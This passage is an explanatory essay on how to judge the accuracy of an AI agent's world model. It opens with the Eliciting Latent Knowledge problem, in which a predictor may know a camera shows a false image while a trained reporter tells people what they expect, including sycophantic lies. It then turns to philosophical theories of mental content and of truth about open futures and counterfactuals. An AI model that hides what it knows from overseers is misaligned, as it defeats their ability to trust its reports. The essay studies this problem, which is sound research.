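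A counterexample shows only that a bad reporter is possible, and training might not produce one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers expect training on easy questions to be enough in practice, because a reporter may most naturally learn to read the answer that the predictor has already computed. Mallen's results give this view some support, since probes trained on easy, correct answers often remained accurate on hard questions that the model answered wrongly.

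Another objection is that the counterexamples treat the predictor as a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities, while a real neural network is much messier. The reply is that a reliable method should also work in tidy cases, and that messiness seems more likely to make honest reporting harder than easier.

Christiano's group focuses on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might fail, with little warning, soon after they surpass people. Testing a method on paper is also faster than training a model, and experimenters can use a counterexample to decide which failure to look for. The poor results on sycophantic lies suggest that confusing the truth with what a person expects is a practical problem, although no reporters were trained on a vault predictor in those experiments.

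In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still calling for proposals.

### Whether the predictor has an answer to report

A deeper objection is that "what the model knows" may have no clear meaning. *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that the direct translator relies on the assumption that the predictor's model and the human's reflect the same reality and that one can be mapped onto the other. If the predictor has no internal feature that corresponds to the diamond, the direct translator has nothing to translate into an answer about it.

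Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list conditions that together would be strong evidence of it. The question must be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the network's computation must reliably correlate with that thing, and the correlation must improve the network's predictions. The last two conditions resemble Harding's criteria of information and use, which the Sokoban arrows appeared to meet.

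The conditions also imply that a vault predictor might not encode the diamond's location. Once a camera shows only a false image, the location may no longer affect any image that the predictor has to predict, so the network might not contain the right answer to "Where is it now?" The predictor would still need to encode that the camera no longer shows the room, because that explains the images. An honest report of that fact would be enough for the owners to reject the plan.

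Friedl's group defines honesty more precisely by representing an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. An honest agent's answers match that model, even if the model is wrong. This definition makes the problem clear enough for a proof, but it assumes the agent has such a model.

Even with that assumption, some human concepts have no exact counterpart in the AI's model. Christiano's group imagines people who think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI system that knows about viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, "miasma" is the closest answer in the people's terms, but it is clearly wrong if someone poisoned the guests. The group sets aside cases where the right translation is debatable and asks only that the AI avoid plainly false answers, such as saying the diamond is in the vault when it has left the building.

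## The frog and the pellet: what makes an anticipated outcome true or false

A frog shoots out its tongue to catch small dark objects that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a small dark pellet. When it does, it seems to have made a mistake, as though it had expected food and got something else. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what the frog anticipated and whether its internal state was false.

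The same uncertainty affects tests of artificial agents, because a tester can't score a prediction without knowing what the agent is predicting. Bush and colleagues, for example, interpreted certain activity in the Sokoban network as being about where boxes would go. A theory of *mental content* tries to explain why an internal state is about one thing rather than another, and therefore what would make it true or false.

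The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause the frog's state, but the pellet caused it too, so the state would mean "fly or pellet" and would be true of the pellet. This theory makes error impossible, because the cause of any apparent error becomes part of what the state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat.

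As a repair, the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that false uses of a representation depend on true ones, but not the other way round. If someone mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night, the mistake depends on the fact that cows also cause the thought "cow". Cows would still cause that thought even if horses never did. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, objects that a poison can show the same pattern. A poison molecule may trigger a cell only because it mimics one of the body's own signalling molecules, which would work without the poison. Something has gone wrong in the cell, but the cell hasn't represented anything falsely.

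### Two harder cases

The pellet is a fairly easy case, because the frog's action fails to get it any food. Two other cases separate the accuracy of an anticipation from the success of the action:

- **Cancelling errors.** A drop of water on the frog's eye makes a fly appear 1 cm to the left of its true position. The frog aims at that spot, but a fresh injury makes its tongue land 1 cm to the right of where it aims. It catches the fly.
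- **Bad luck.** A fly is exactly where the frog locates it, well within reach. As the frog snaps, a leaf falls in front of its tongue, and the fly escapes.

Most people would probably say that the first frog was wrong about where the fly was, although it got a meal, and that the second frog was right, although it went hungry. The main theories of content don't all agree.

### An action that the situation allows

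Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, calls his theory interactivism. His *Interactivism* starts from the problem of choosing what to do. A frog might have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. To choose between the actions open to it, the frog needs some internal record of them. Bickhard calls each entry in this record an *indication*. An indication that a tongue flick is possible is true if the situation supports that action and false if it doesn't. If the frog acts and things don't go as indicated, the frog itself can detect the failure.

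This explanation would be circular if the frog first had to represent the outcome of its action. Bickhard avoids this by making the indicated outcome a later state of the frog's own nervous system, not an event outside it. Similarly, a computer program can store a pointer to one of its subroutines and another to the state in which that subroutine should end, without representing either. When the subroutine finishes, the program is either in that state or not, and this can affect what it does next.

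On this theory, the frog's eyes only sort situations into types and don't represent that a fly is present. One type leads the frog to indicate that it can snap and eat. The frog will survive if most situations of that type contain a fly, but it doesn't need to represent this fact. The indication presupposes that the conditions for a successful snap hold. Bickhard thinks nobody could list them all.

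Whether the frog's indication was true therefore depends on which internal state its snap should lead to. If that state is the feeling of catching and swallowing something, the pellet produces it, so the indication was true. If only digestible food produces the state, the indication was false, and the frog can detect the error when the state doesn't follow.

Interactivism seems to give the wrong verdicts in the two harder cases. It implies that the frog with two cancelling errors had a true indication, because it reached the indicated state, and that the frog whose tongue hit the leaf had a false one, because it didn't. But in Bickhard's theory an indication can cover several possible outcomes, so if the frog was prepared for a miss as well as a catch, hitting the leaf wouldn't make its indication false. Indications can also form chains, in which one action makes another possible. If the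 frog with the wet eye first had to hop towards the fly, it might land in the wrong place and discover the error that its tongue injury had hidden.

### What the state is for

*Teleosemantics* bases content on biological function. Most of its supporters define a body part's function as what natural selection favoured it for doing, so a heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. An internal state can likewise have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so, which makes error possible.

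Ruth Millikan's version is the best known. The newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* applies it to the frog as follows:

1. One system produces the internal state, and another uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces the state and the prey-catching system responds to it.
2. The function of the prey-catching system is to provide food, because that is how it helped the frog's ancestors survive.
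3. On the occasions when it did provide food, the state corresponded to something in the world that helps explain the success. That something was food at a certain place and time.
4. The state therefore means that there is frog food at this place now.

The pellet isn't food, so the state is false. The chapter *Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call and look up when they hear another. Each call is true when the response to it helps the monkeys survive, so the first is about leopards and the second is about eagles.

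Millikan's theory matches our ordinary judgments in the harder cases. When the errors cancel, the frog's state represents the food as 1 cm from its actual location, so the state is false. The frog still eats, but not in the way that explains its ancestors' success. In the bad-luck case, the state is true because there is food where the state represents it.

The first verdict depends on both errors being new. Suppose that for thousands of generations, every frog of this species had seen flies 1 cm too far to the left and had a tongue that landed 1 cm too far to the right. In every successful snap, the state that seems to place a fly at a given spot would then have corresponded to a fly 1 cm to the right of that spot. By Millikan's reasoning, the state would mean that the fly is 1 cm to the right, and the frog would be making no error.

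Karen Neander held that the content of a perceptual state depends on what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, not on what the rest of the animal gains from it. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, so in her view the state represents such things. It is therefore true of the pellet, but would be false if a fault in the frog's eye produced it when nothing was there. The frog with the wet eye is wrong about where the small dark thing is, and the frog that hits the leaf is right.

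Fred Dretske based content on *indication* in a different sense from Bickhard's. For Dretske, a state indicates a fact if, under normal background conditions, the state never occurs unless the fact holds. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only as long as nothing else ever rings it. A state comes to represent a fact when learning or evolution puts it in control of a movement because it indicates that fact. The state then has the function of indicating the fact, and can fail to do so in new surroundings.

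Suppose a frog learned to snap in a tank where every moving speck was a fly. The internal state that triggers its snap could have acquired the function of indicating flies, so it would be false of a pellet that someone dropped in later. But if one speck in a thousand had been a drifting seed, the state would sometimes have occurred without a fly. By Dretske's strict standard, it would then never have indicated flies, so it couldn't have acquired the function of indicating them.

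### What would make the action succeed

Another group of theories starts from the success of actions. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) traces the idea to a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey. In Ramsey's example, a chicken avoids certain caterpillars. This is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that they are. By the same reasoning, snapping is useful to a hungry frog if and only if food is within reach, so a frog that snaps at a pellet falsely believes that food is within reach.

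J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs. In his version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. "Any desire" matters because a single action reveals little. For example, a frog that wanted only to hit moving specks would succeed by hitting the pellet.

An action also depends on several beliefs at once. Supporters of success semantics therefore compare many actions that share a belief, much as one solves several equations for the same unknown. Suppose the frog with the wet eye also used its belief about the fly's position to decide where to hop. The hop doesn't involve the tongue, so nothing would cancel the error about position, and the frog would land 1 cm off. The belief about position is false because actions based on it would fail if the frog's other beliefs were true. If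 we applied Ramsey's "if and only if" to the successful snap alone, we would wrongly conclude that the belief was true.

Bad luck causes more trouble for this theory. If true beliefs guarantee success, every failure must involve a false belief. The philosophers Robert Brandom and Simon Blackburn object that an action can fail because of an obstacle the agent never thought about. Nanay gives the example of someone who correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. This person fails to get the cookies even though all of their beliefs about the cookies are true.

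Whyte's answer is that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. This *no-impediment belief* is false when the cupboard is locked or a leaf falls, so the frog could be right about the fly and wrong only about the absence of obstacles. Nanay argues that such a belief can't do what Whyte needs:

- If it is whatever belief an agent needs in order to try, it may be only that the action has some chance of success. This can be true even when the action fails.
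- If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then it guarantees success by definition. The theory would no longer explain anything.

*Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the link between truth and success by arguing that an action can rely on beliefs that together guarantee success, even if the agent doesn't explicitly represent every possible obstacle. This makes the theory more plausible for a frog, which surely has no thoughts about falling leaves. But the theory still implies that when the frog fails, something it took for granted was false.

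Nanay would rather limit the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide an action, such as reaching for something. A correct state of this kind makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On this view, the frog that hit the leaf could have been entirely correct. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that neither this revision nor a similar one by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel solves the theory's problems.

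The theory also needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on content. If success means getting what the agent wants, we need to know what makes a frog's desire a desire for food rather than for small dark things. We could define success for a frog as nourishment, but that relies on biological function, as Millikan's theory does.

### How closely a model matches

The psychologist Kenneth Craik thought that a model works because its parts are related in the same way as the parts of the thing it models. His examples included Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but reproduces the pattern of its tides. On this type of theory, a world model is accurate to the extent that its structure matches that of the part of the world the agent uses it to deal with.

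Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* describes a toy car that Robert Cummins uses to illustrate this. The driver inserts a card with a winding groove in it. As the card moves through the car, a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same shape as the path through a maze, the car gets through.

This makes accuracy a matter of degree, but a closer match doesn't always mean a better result. If a maze has 20 turns and the groove matches 19 of them, the card is 95% accurate by a simple count. The car gets stuck immediately if the wrong turn is the first, but almost reaches the exit if it is the last.

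Cummins also distinguishes a representation's content from its *target*, which is what the agent applies it to on a given occasion. The frog applies a representation of a fly to a pellet. The representation matches the pellet's size, darkness, position and speed but not its food value, so it is partly accurate. When the two errors cancel, the representation is wrong only about the fly's position, by 1 cm. In the bad-luck case, it matches the fly completely, although a model that also covered the next half-second would be wrong about the tongue's path.

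The first of Bickhard's two objections is that a card doesn't have a single structure. If the car followed changes in magnetism along the groove instead of the groove's shape, the same card would steer it along a different path. The relevant structure therefore depends on how the system reads the card. This also matters for the frogs that inherited two cancelling errors, because the representation, as their tongues use it, would match the fly's position perfectly.

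The second objection is that structure alone doesn't determine the target. If the driver wants the car to hit a certain spot on the maze wall, a card that matches the path to the exit is no longer accurate. Similarly, the frog's representation is almost perfect if its target is the dark speck, but seriously wrong if its target is food. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Cummins seems to think that functions determine targets, which would make his theory partly teleological.

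Millikan's theory also has a structural requirement, that differences between representations correspond systematically to differences in the world. A honeybee's dance, for example, shows other bees the direction and distance of nectar, and a change in the dance corresponds to a change in the location. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) examines this condition in detail. In his own theory, Shea counts a structural match only if the system uses it to perform its functions. One of his examples is the network of cells in a rat's brain that fire at particular places and help the rat choose a route. Shea's requirement rules out accidental matches and, like Cummins's theory, relies on function.

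The table compares the verdicts.

| Theory | Snapping at the pellet | Two errors cancel | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bickhard | False if the indicated internal state doesn't follow | True | False, unless the frog was prepared for a miss |
| Millikan | False | False about the fly's position | True |
| Neander | True | False about the position | True |
| Dretske | False if the frog learned where every speck was a fly | False about the position | True |
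| Whyte | False | False about the position | True about the fly, but false that nothing was in the way |
| Cummins | Partly accurate | Slightly inaccurate | Accurate |

### Fly, food or dark speck

Millikan and Neander disagree about the pellet because biological history seems to fit several descriptions equally well. When a snap fed one of the frog's ancestors, the tongue had usually caught something that was at once a fly, food and a small dark moving thing, so natural selection favoured snapping at all three. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces this *indeterminacy problem* to Fodor's work in 1990 and notes that it has done much to persuade people that theories based on biological history will fail.

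Dretske illustrated a version of the problem with marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their death. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

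Dretske's answer in 1986 was that an animal needs to be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz or their shadow, no fixed list of sights and sounds would capture what its state indicates. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is eventually complete. Dretske's requirement also seems to rule out errors in perception that an animal is born with.

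Millikan's solution is to look at the system that uses the state. Only the presence of food explains why snapping helped the frog's ancestors, since neither light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog, and being dark and small doesn't make an object nourishing. Neander objected that this reasoning seems to make the content too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is nearby, so the state would seem to mean "food that is not infected, when no crow is near", and so on. In the bad-luck case, the list of conditions would include "and no leaf is about to fall", which would make the frog's state false.

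Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of producing a state with such a specific meaning, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information. The same reply should exclude the leaf. But it makes the content depend partly on what the frog can detect, and critics ask whether that fits her original theory. A related worry is that the content would have to include oxygen and gravity, since the frog also needed them to benefit from its catch. Some of Millikan's interpreters answer that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, which excludes oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the frog sees a speck.

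Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an invented story about the kimu, colour-blind animals that live near a predator called the snorf. A mutation gives some kimu an internal state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red", but Millikan's theory implies that it means something like "no snorf here".

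Neander's theory avoids this result, but it does not easily explain why the frog's state is about an object rather than the light coming from it. A forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar, listed on PhilArchive, examines Peter Schulte's attempt to solve this problem. Schulte relies on perceptual constancies, such as the ability to see an object as the same colour when the lighting changes.

Whether the frog's internal state means "food" or "dark speck" also changes what kind of mistake the frog makes. If it means "food", the frog is wrong about what is in front of it but may be right about what snapping at food does. If it means "dark speck", the frog is right about what is in front of it, and any mistake must be in its expectation that snapping at a speck will get it food.

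That expectation may not be a mistake either, if most specks near the pond are food and the frog expects a snap to succeed only most of the time. To find out whether the frog's expectations are accurate, a tester would have to vary the proportion of specks that are food and see whether the frog's willingness to snap changed.

Some philosophers accept that the content of simple states is indeterminate. A tester can still judge such a state by choosing cases in which it is true on every plausible reading or false on every one. If a flash of light makes the frog snap at empty air, its state is false whether it means "fly", "food" or "dark speck".

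Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object more generally that teleosemantics explains only a simpler relation between an animal and its surroundings, not genuine content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection depends on two separate requirements, that content can be true or false and that it distinguishes between different descriptions of the same thing. The pellet shows why it helps to separate them. If the only candidate meanings were "fly" and "food", the frog's state would be false of the pellet even if nothing settled which of the two it meant.

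### A frog with no history

Suppose molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a living frog. The copy would snap at flies and pellets just as the original does. But it would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing. According to Millikan, its organs would therefore have no functions and its internal states no content, so it couldn't be wrong about the pellet. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that forms when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the widespread intuition that Swampman would have thoughts about the world, and that any theory that denies this is mistaken.

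Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the theory is about what content really is, and that intuitions about such strange cases are a poor guide to this, just as being able to recognise water didn't tell people what it was made of. Many philosophers also accept, for other reasons, that two physically identical people can have thoughts about different things if their surroundings or pasts differ. The copy might also acquire content later, once learning had given its states functions.

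Bickhard, discussing Millikan's similar case of a lion, argues that the problem is more than a conflict with intuition. The copy and the original behave identically, so having a function makes no difference to what either does. If content depends on such functions, it can't help explain behaviour. He adds that the problem also arises in real evolution. When a useful new organ first appears, it has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory it has no function, even though it already does what natural selection will later favour.

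One could reply that other real differences also depend entirely on history. For example, a perfect forgery can be spent in a shop just as a genuine banknote can. But money has its status because people treat it as money, and Bickhard argues that representation can't work that way. People's judgements about what the frog represents are themselves representations, so they would need an explanation too.

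In Bickhard's theory, a process has a function if it now helps to keep the system going. A candle flame helps keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in oxygen. A bacterium does more, because it keeps swimming when the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles to change direction when it isn't. The copied frog's snapping would help keep it alive from the start, so its first snap could already involve a true or false indication.

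### Whether the frog has to be able to detect its error

Bickhard mainly objects that the other theories don't explain how an animal could find out it is wrong. He requires *system-detectable error*, which is error that the system making it can at least potentially detect. In his view, a state represents something for a frog only if it can be wrong for the frog, not just for a scientist watching it.

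A frog knows nothing about its ancestors, so it can't compare what its state is supposed to represent with what is really in front of it. Even if it knew the first, it would need another representation of the pellet to make the comparison, and would then have to check that one too. Sceptics have long used the same argument to claim that nobody can know whether their beliefs are true, because nobody can step outside their own mind to check. Bickhard replies that animals do learn from their mistakes, so a theory that makes this impossible must be false. In his theory, the frog only has to compare the internal state it was prepared for with the one it reaches.

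Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, warns that scientists can easily mistake their own knowledge for the animal's. A researcher who records from a frog's brain can see both the neural activity and the pattern of light that caused it, and may conclude that the activity is a code for the light. The frog has no access to that relationship. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they probe a neural network, because they choose which fact the probe has to read.

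A supporter of Millikan or Dretske could reply that being wrong is separate from finding out that one is wrong. Suppose a frog swallows an insect that looks like a fly, gets stung, and then avoids similar insects. To learn this, the frog needs only the sting and a way to link the sting to what it saw. It doesn't need to know what its visual state means or how its ancestors lived. Bickhard could answer that the sting corrects the frog only because the frog was prepared for something else, and that this preparation is the basic form of representation.

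A strict rule that every error must be detectable would also exclude some mistakes that seem obvious. If a pellet felt and tasted exactly like a fly and did the frog no harm, the frog might never find out that it hadn't eaten one. Bickhard requires only that a system can sometimes detect its errors, even if unreliably. But because his theory defines success by the frog's own internal state, eating the pellet may not be an error at all. Conversely, a frog with a numb tongue could catch a real fly and still fail to reach the state it was prepared for, so its indication would count as false.

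The stolen diamond raises the same difficulty. The camera recorded the image the vault's system had predicted, so the system detected no error. If content depends only on outcomes the system can check, its prediction was true, and only the owners were wrong about the diamond. If its internal state has the function of tracking the diamond itself, the system could also be wrong, even though none of its readings would reveal the mistake.

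A tester can record the two kinds of error separately. The first test is to compare the agent's prediction with the outcome that matters to the tester, using evidence the agent may not have. The second is to check whether a failed prediction changes what the agent does next, as it does in EvoBelief. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets would fail the second test, whichever theory of what it expected is right.

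## The sea battle and the action not taken: truth about open futures

Even when a tester knows exactly what a prediction means, there may not yet be a fact that makes it true or false. In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, which has the modern title *The Sea-Fight Tomorrow*, Aristotle asked whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. Philosophers call statements about future events that may or may not happen *future contingents*.

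Suppose one man predicts a sea battle, another denies it, and one of them is already right. If it is true now that there will be a battle, it seems nothing can prevent it. The same would follow if someone had made the prediction ten thousand years ago, or if nobody had ever made it. Admirals would then have no reason to deliberate. Aristotle rejected this conclusion because people plainly do affect the future by deliberating and acting, and because some things that could happen never do. For example, a coat that someone could cut in half may wear out first.

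Aristotle concluded that a battle must either take place tomorrow or not, but that neither result is necessary. Scholars have disagreed since antiquity about what this implies for the two predictions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents*. On the reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* presents as most plausible, neither prediction is true or false yet, although "there will be a battle or there won't" is already true. Aristotle would then reject *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is true or false, but keep *excluded middle*, the principle that "p or not p" is always true.

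### Two branches

Time can be drawn as a line that runs from the past to today and then splits. The upper branch leads to a tomorrow with a battle, and the lower branch to one without. Both are real possibilities, not just things that nobody can rule out. Today, someone predicts a battle.

One way to keep ordinary two-valued truth is to suppose that one branch is already marked, as if with a thin red line, as the one history will take. William of Ockham held a view like this in the fourteenth century. It fits how people talk after the event. If Rob says mid-race that a horse will win, and it does, we tell him that what he said was true, without implying that the horse couldn't have lost. But MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, objects that if one branch is already marked, the other was never really possible. Ockham's defenders reply that a thing can be possible even though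 it isn't going to happen. David Lewis instead replaced the fork with two separate worlds that match until today and then differ. MacFarlane thinks this also gives up the open future, because each speaker then has only one possible future.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave the prediction a third truth value, indeterminate, written as ½, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The negation of a statement gets 1 minus its value, and "p or q" gets the higher of the two values. "There will be a battle" and "there won't be a battle" are then both ½, so "there will be a battle or there won't" is also ½, though it ought to be 1.

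A different rule for "or" wouldn't help. Suppose "there will be an eclipse" is also indeterminate. Then "a battle or no eclipse" combines the same two truth values as "a battle or no battle", so any rule based only on those values must give both statements the same result. But "a battle or no eclipse" could turn out false, while "a battle or no battle" must be true.

Arthur Prior, who founded the modern logic of tense, worked out two readings of "will". On the *Peircean* reading, named after C. S. Peirce, "there will be a battle" means that there is a battle on every branch. That statement is therefore false today, and so is "there will be no battle". Prior preferred this reading because he thought nothing could make a statement about a free choice true before the choice was made. An odd consequence is that someone in the middle of tomorrow's battle would have to say that it was false yesterday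 that there would be one.

Prior's *Ockhamist* reading evaluates "will" along one branch at a time, so the prediction is true along the upper branch and false along the lower one. It has no truth value until someone specifies a branch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* notes that this reading leaves out Ockham's own idea of a true future.

Thomason built on this in 1970 with a method called *supervaluations*, which he took from Bas van Fraassen. A statement is true if it is true along every branch, false if it is false along every branch, and otherwise neither. "There will be a battle" is neither, but "there will be a battle or there won't" is true because it holds along both branches. A drawback is that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is. The method also makes truth much like inevitability, so Rob's prediction wasn't true when he made it, even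 though the horse won.

MacFarlane's solution is to make the prediction's truth depend on when someone judges it. The only branches that count are those that pass through both the moment of the prediction and the moment of the judgement. If someone judges the prediction today, both branches count, so it is neither true nor false. During tomorrow's battle, only the upper branch counts, so the same prediction is true.

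Gareth Evans had objected to views like this because, if an assertion can be correct at one time and not at another, it is unclear what a speaker should aim at. MacFarlane replies that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it whenever someone raises a good challenge, and to withdrawing it if the defence fails. The speaker can defend the prediction tomorrow by pointing at the ships. Besson and Hattiangadi (2020), in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation*, argue that his account refutes itself even if all its assumptions are granted.

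The table compares the verdicts, supposing that the battle takes place.

| Account | "There will be a battle", judged today | The same prediction, judged during the battle | "There will be a battle or there won't", judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued truth with a marked branch | True | True | True |
| Łukasiewicz | Indeterminate | Was indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Prior, Peircean | False | Was false | False |
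| Prior, Ockhamist | True along one branch, false along the other | True along the only branch left | True along both branches |
| Thomason | Neither | Was neither | True |
| MacFarlane | Neither | True | True |

These accounts differ over whether the prediction was already right when the speaker made it. That matters less for scoring forecasts than it might seem to, because under all of them, anyone who looks out to sea tomorrow can see whether there is a battle and compare that with the prediction.

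### If the admiral attacked

Waiting doesn't settle the predictions a planner makes most, which are about actions it doesn't take. Suppose an admiral thinks the enemy would flee if he attacked, but he stays in port to save fuel. "If the admiral attacked, the enemy would flee" is then a *counterfactual*, a conditional about something that doesn't happen. On the diagram, today's fork leads either to staying in port or to attacking, and the attack branch splits again into flight and a fight. The admiral takes the port branch, so nobody ever sees whether the enemy would have fled.

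Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theories of counterfactuals around 1970. Both consider possible worlds where the admiral attacks but that are otherwise as similar to ours as possible. Stalnaker evaluates the conditional at a single closest world. The enemy either flees in that world or doesn't, so either "the enemy would flee" or "the enemy would not flee" is true.

Lewis allows several worlds to tie for closest, and "would flee" is true only if the enemy flees in all of them. If the enemy flees in some and fights in others, "would flee" and "would not flee" are both false. We can truly say only that the enemy might flee and might not.

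Lewis's "would" works much like Prior's Peircean "will", since one contrary case makes it false. Stalnaker treated ties between closest worlds as Thomason treated branches. If two worlds tie and the outcome occurs in only one of them, neither "it would have occurred" nor "it would not have occurred" is definitely true, but it is still true that one or the other holds.

Stalnaker's view fits the way people argue. If one officer says that the enemy would have fled and another says that they wouldn't have, it seems that one of them must be right. But it is hard to say what would make that officer right if the enemy never had to decide and their decision would have been a matter of chance.

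Some philosophers answer that there are basic facts about what would have happened. Hájek, who rejects this view, traces a precursor of it in *Contra counterfactism* to the followers of the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, who held that God knows what every person would freely do in any circumstances. On the diagram, the view adds a thin red line leading out of every fork, including those that history never reaches. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green argued that anyone who believes in a marked future needs these extra lines, because people also talk about what would follow if a coin landed the other way. A planner that rolls out ten steps of an attack would need a line at every fork along the way.

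### Whether most counterfactuals are false

His own position is more radical, as its title announces: Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. A weblog entry with the same title, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), sets out the main argument, which runs as follows for the admiral:

1. If the enemy might not flee when attacked, it is false that they would flee.
2. If there is any chance at all that the admiral attacks and the enemy doesn't flee, then they might not flee.
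3. There is nearly always some such chance, however small.
4. So it is false that the enemy would flee.

A 99.9% chance of flight doesn't make "if the admiral attacked, the enemy would flee" true. The same reasoning applies to "if you dropped the cup, it would fall", provided physics leaves the cup some minute chance of not falling. Vagueness causes the same problem, because "if the admiral attacked" doesn't specify the hour or the number of ships, and the enemy might flee from forty ships but not from four.

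The argument is weaker for a deterministic game in which a tester can specify the exact state and action, because neither chance nor vagueness can then make the result different. When He and colleagues replayed action sequences that MuZero would never have chosen, there was a definite fact about the reward each would bring.

In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan observes that few philosophers accept Hájek's conclusion, but questions whether Hájek's opponents can be confident that rebutting his argument is enough to defeat the conclusion. These opponents dispute different steps of the argument.

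One reply denies step 1. A commenter on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website argues that "the enemy could flee" and "the enemy would not flee" can both be true, although they can't both have a chance of 1. They seem to clash because nobody could be certain of both. This reply fits Stalnaker's theory, in which the single closest world can be one where the less likely thing happens. Like that theory, it needs an account of what makes that world the closest.

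Another reply keeps Lewis's approach but changes which worlds count as close. Williams (2007) considers conditionals whose first part makes the second very probable but not certain, so that they could fail only through a run of unlikely coincidences. If worlds with such coincidences count as more distant, the ordinary conditional can be true. This might allow the claim about the falling cup to be true. It wouldn't do the same for the admiral's claim if the enemy had a 30% chance of fighting, because a fight wouldn't require a run of unlikely coincidences.

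A third option is to let a counterfactual be true even if it has exceptions. Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, proposes that "if the match were struck, it would light" is true when the probability of its lighting, given that someone strikes it, is high. Leitgeb (2012) develops the proposal and uses it to assess the claim that most counterfactuals are false. However, a simple cut-off would have the awkward result that two counterfactuals could be true while their conjunction was false. If "high" meant at least 0.9, and each of two enemy ships would independently flee with probability 0.9, it would be true of each ship that it would flee, but false that both would, because the probability of both fleeing is 0.81.

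Accepting Hájek's argument also makes it hard to keep trusting ordinary predictions. *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism* draws a parallel between counterfactuals and predictions. If a small chance of failure makes "the enemy would flee" false, similar reasoning leaves us knowing very little about what will happen, which few people who make plans could accept.

### A forecast of 0.7

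A planner can avoid much of this dispute by predicting a probability. Aristotle already allowed that one of two open outcomes may be more likely than the other. Hájek (2014) describes Dorothy Edgington's view that our confidence in a conditional should equal the conditional probability of its second part on the supposition of the first. Hájek (2025) argues for replacing the "most similar worlds" approach with conditional chances. One of his objections is that similarity makes absurdly specific conditionals true. For example, if the admiral sent ten ships, the closest world in which he sent more is presumably one in which he sent eleven, so it would be true that if he had sent more than ten, he would have sent exactly eleven.

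Suppose the admiral's world model gives the enemy a 0.7 chance of fleeing if he attacks. He attacks, and the enemy fights. As with the robot's pushes on a door, one outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong, so a tester has to compare the forecast with something other than that single outcome.

The most direct test compares the forecast with the objective chance. The forecast of 0.7 that the enemy would flee was exactly right if the chance was 0.7, whatever the enemy did. It was right even if the admiral stayed in port, so the objective chance is the natural standard for actions not taken. In a simulator, the transition function gives this chance.

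But this standard assumes that such a chance exists. If the enemy captain already had sealed orders to fight, the chance of flight was arguably 0, and the 0.7 described only the admiral's ignorance. A tester can avoid this problem by specifying what the state includes. The chance might be 0.7 if the state includes only the enemy's numbers, but it would be 0 if the state also includes the orders. Both figures are correct for their own state, so a forecast can be accurate under one and badly off under the other. Outside a simulator, the tester also has to estimate the chance from repeated trials, which requires all the assumptions of the next standard.

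That standard is the forecaster's average score over many cases, using a rule such as the Brier score. It requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not a view about chance. But it assumes that the recorded cases are a fair sample of those the tester cares about, and an agent that chooses its own actions will usually break this assumption.

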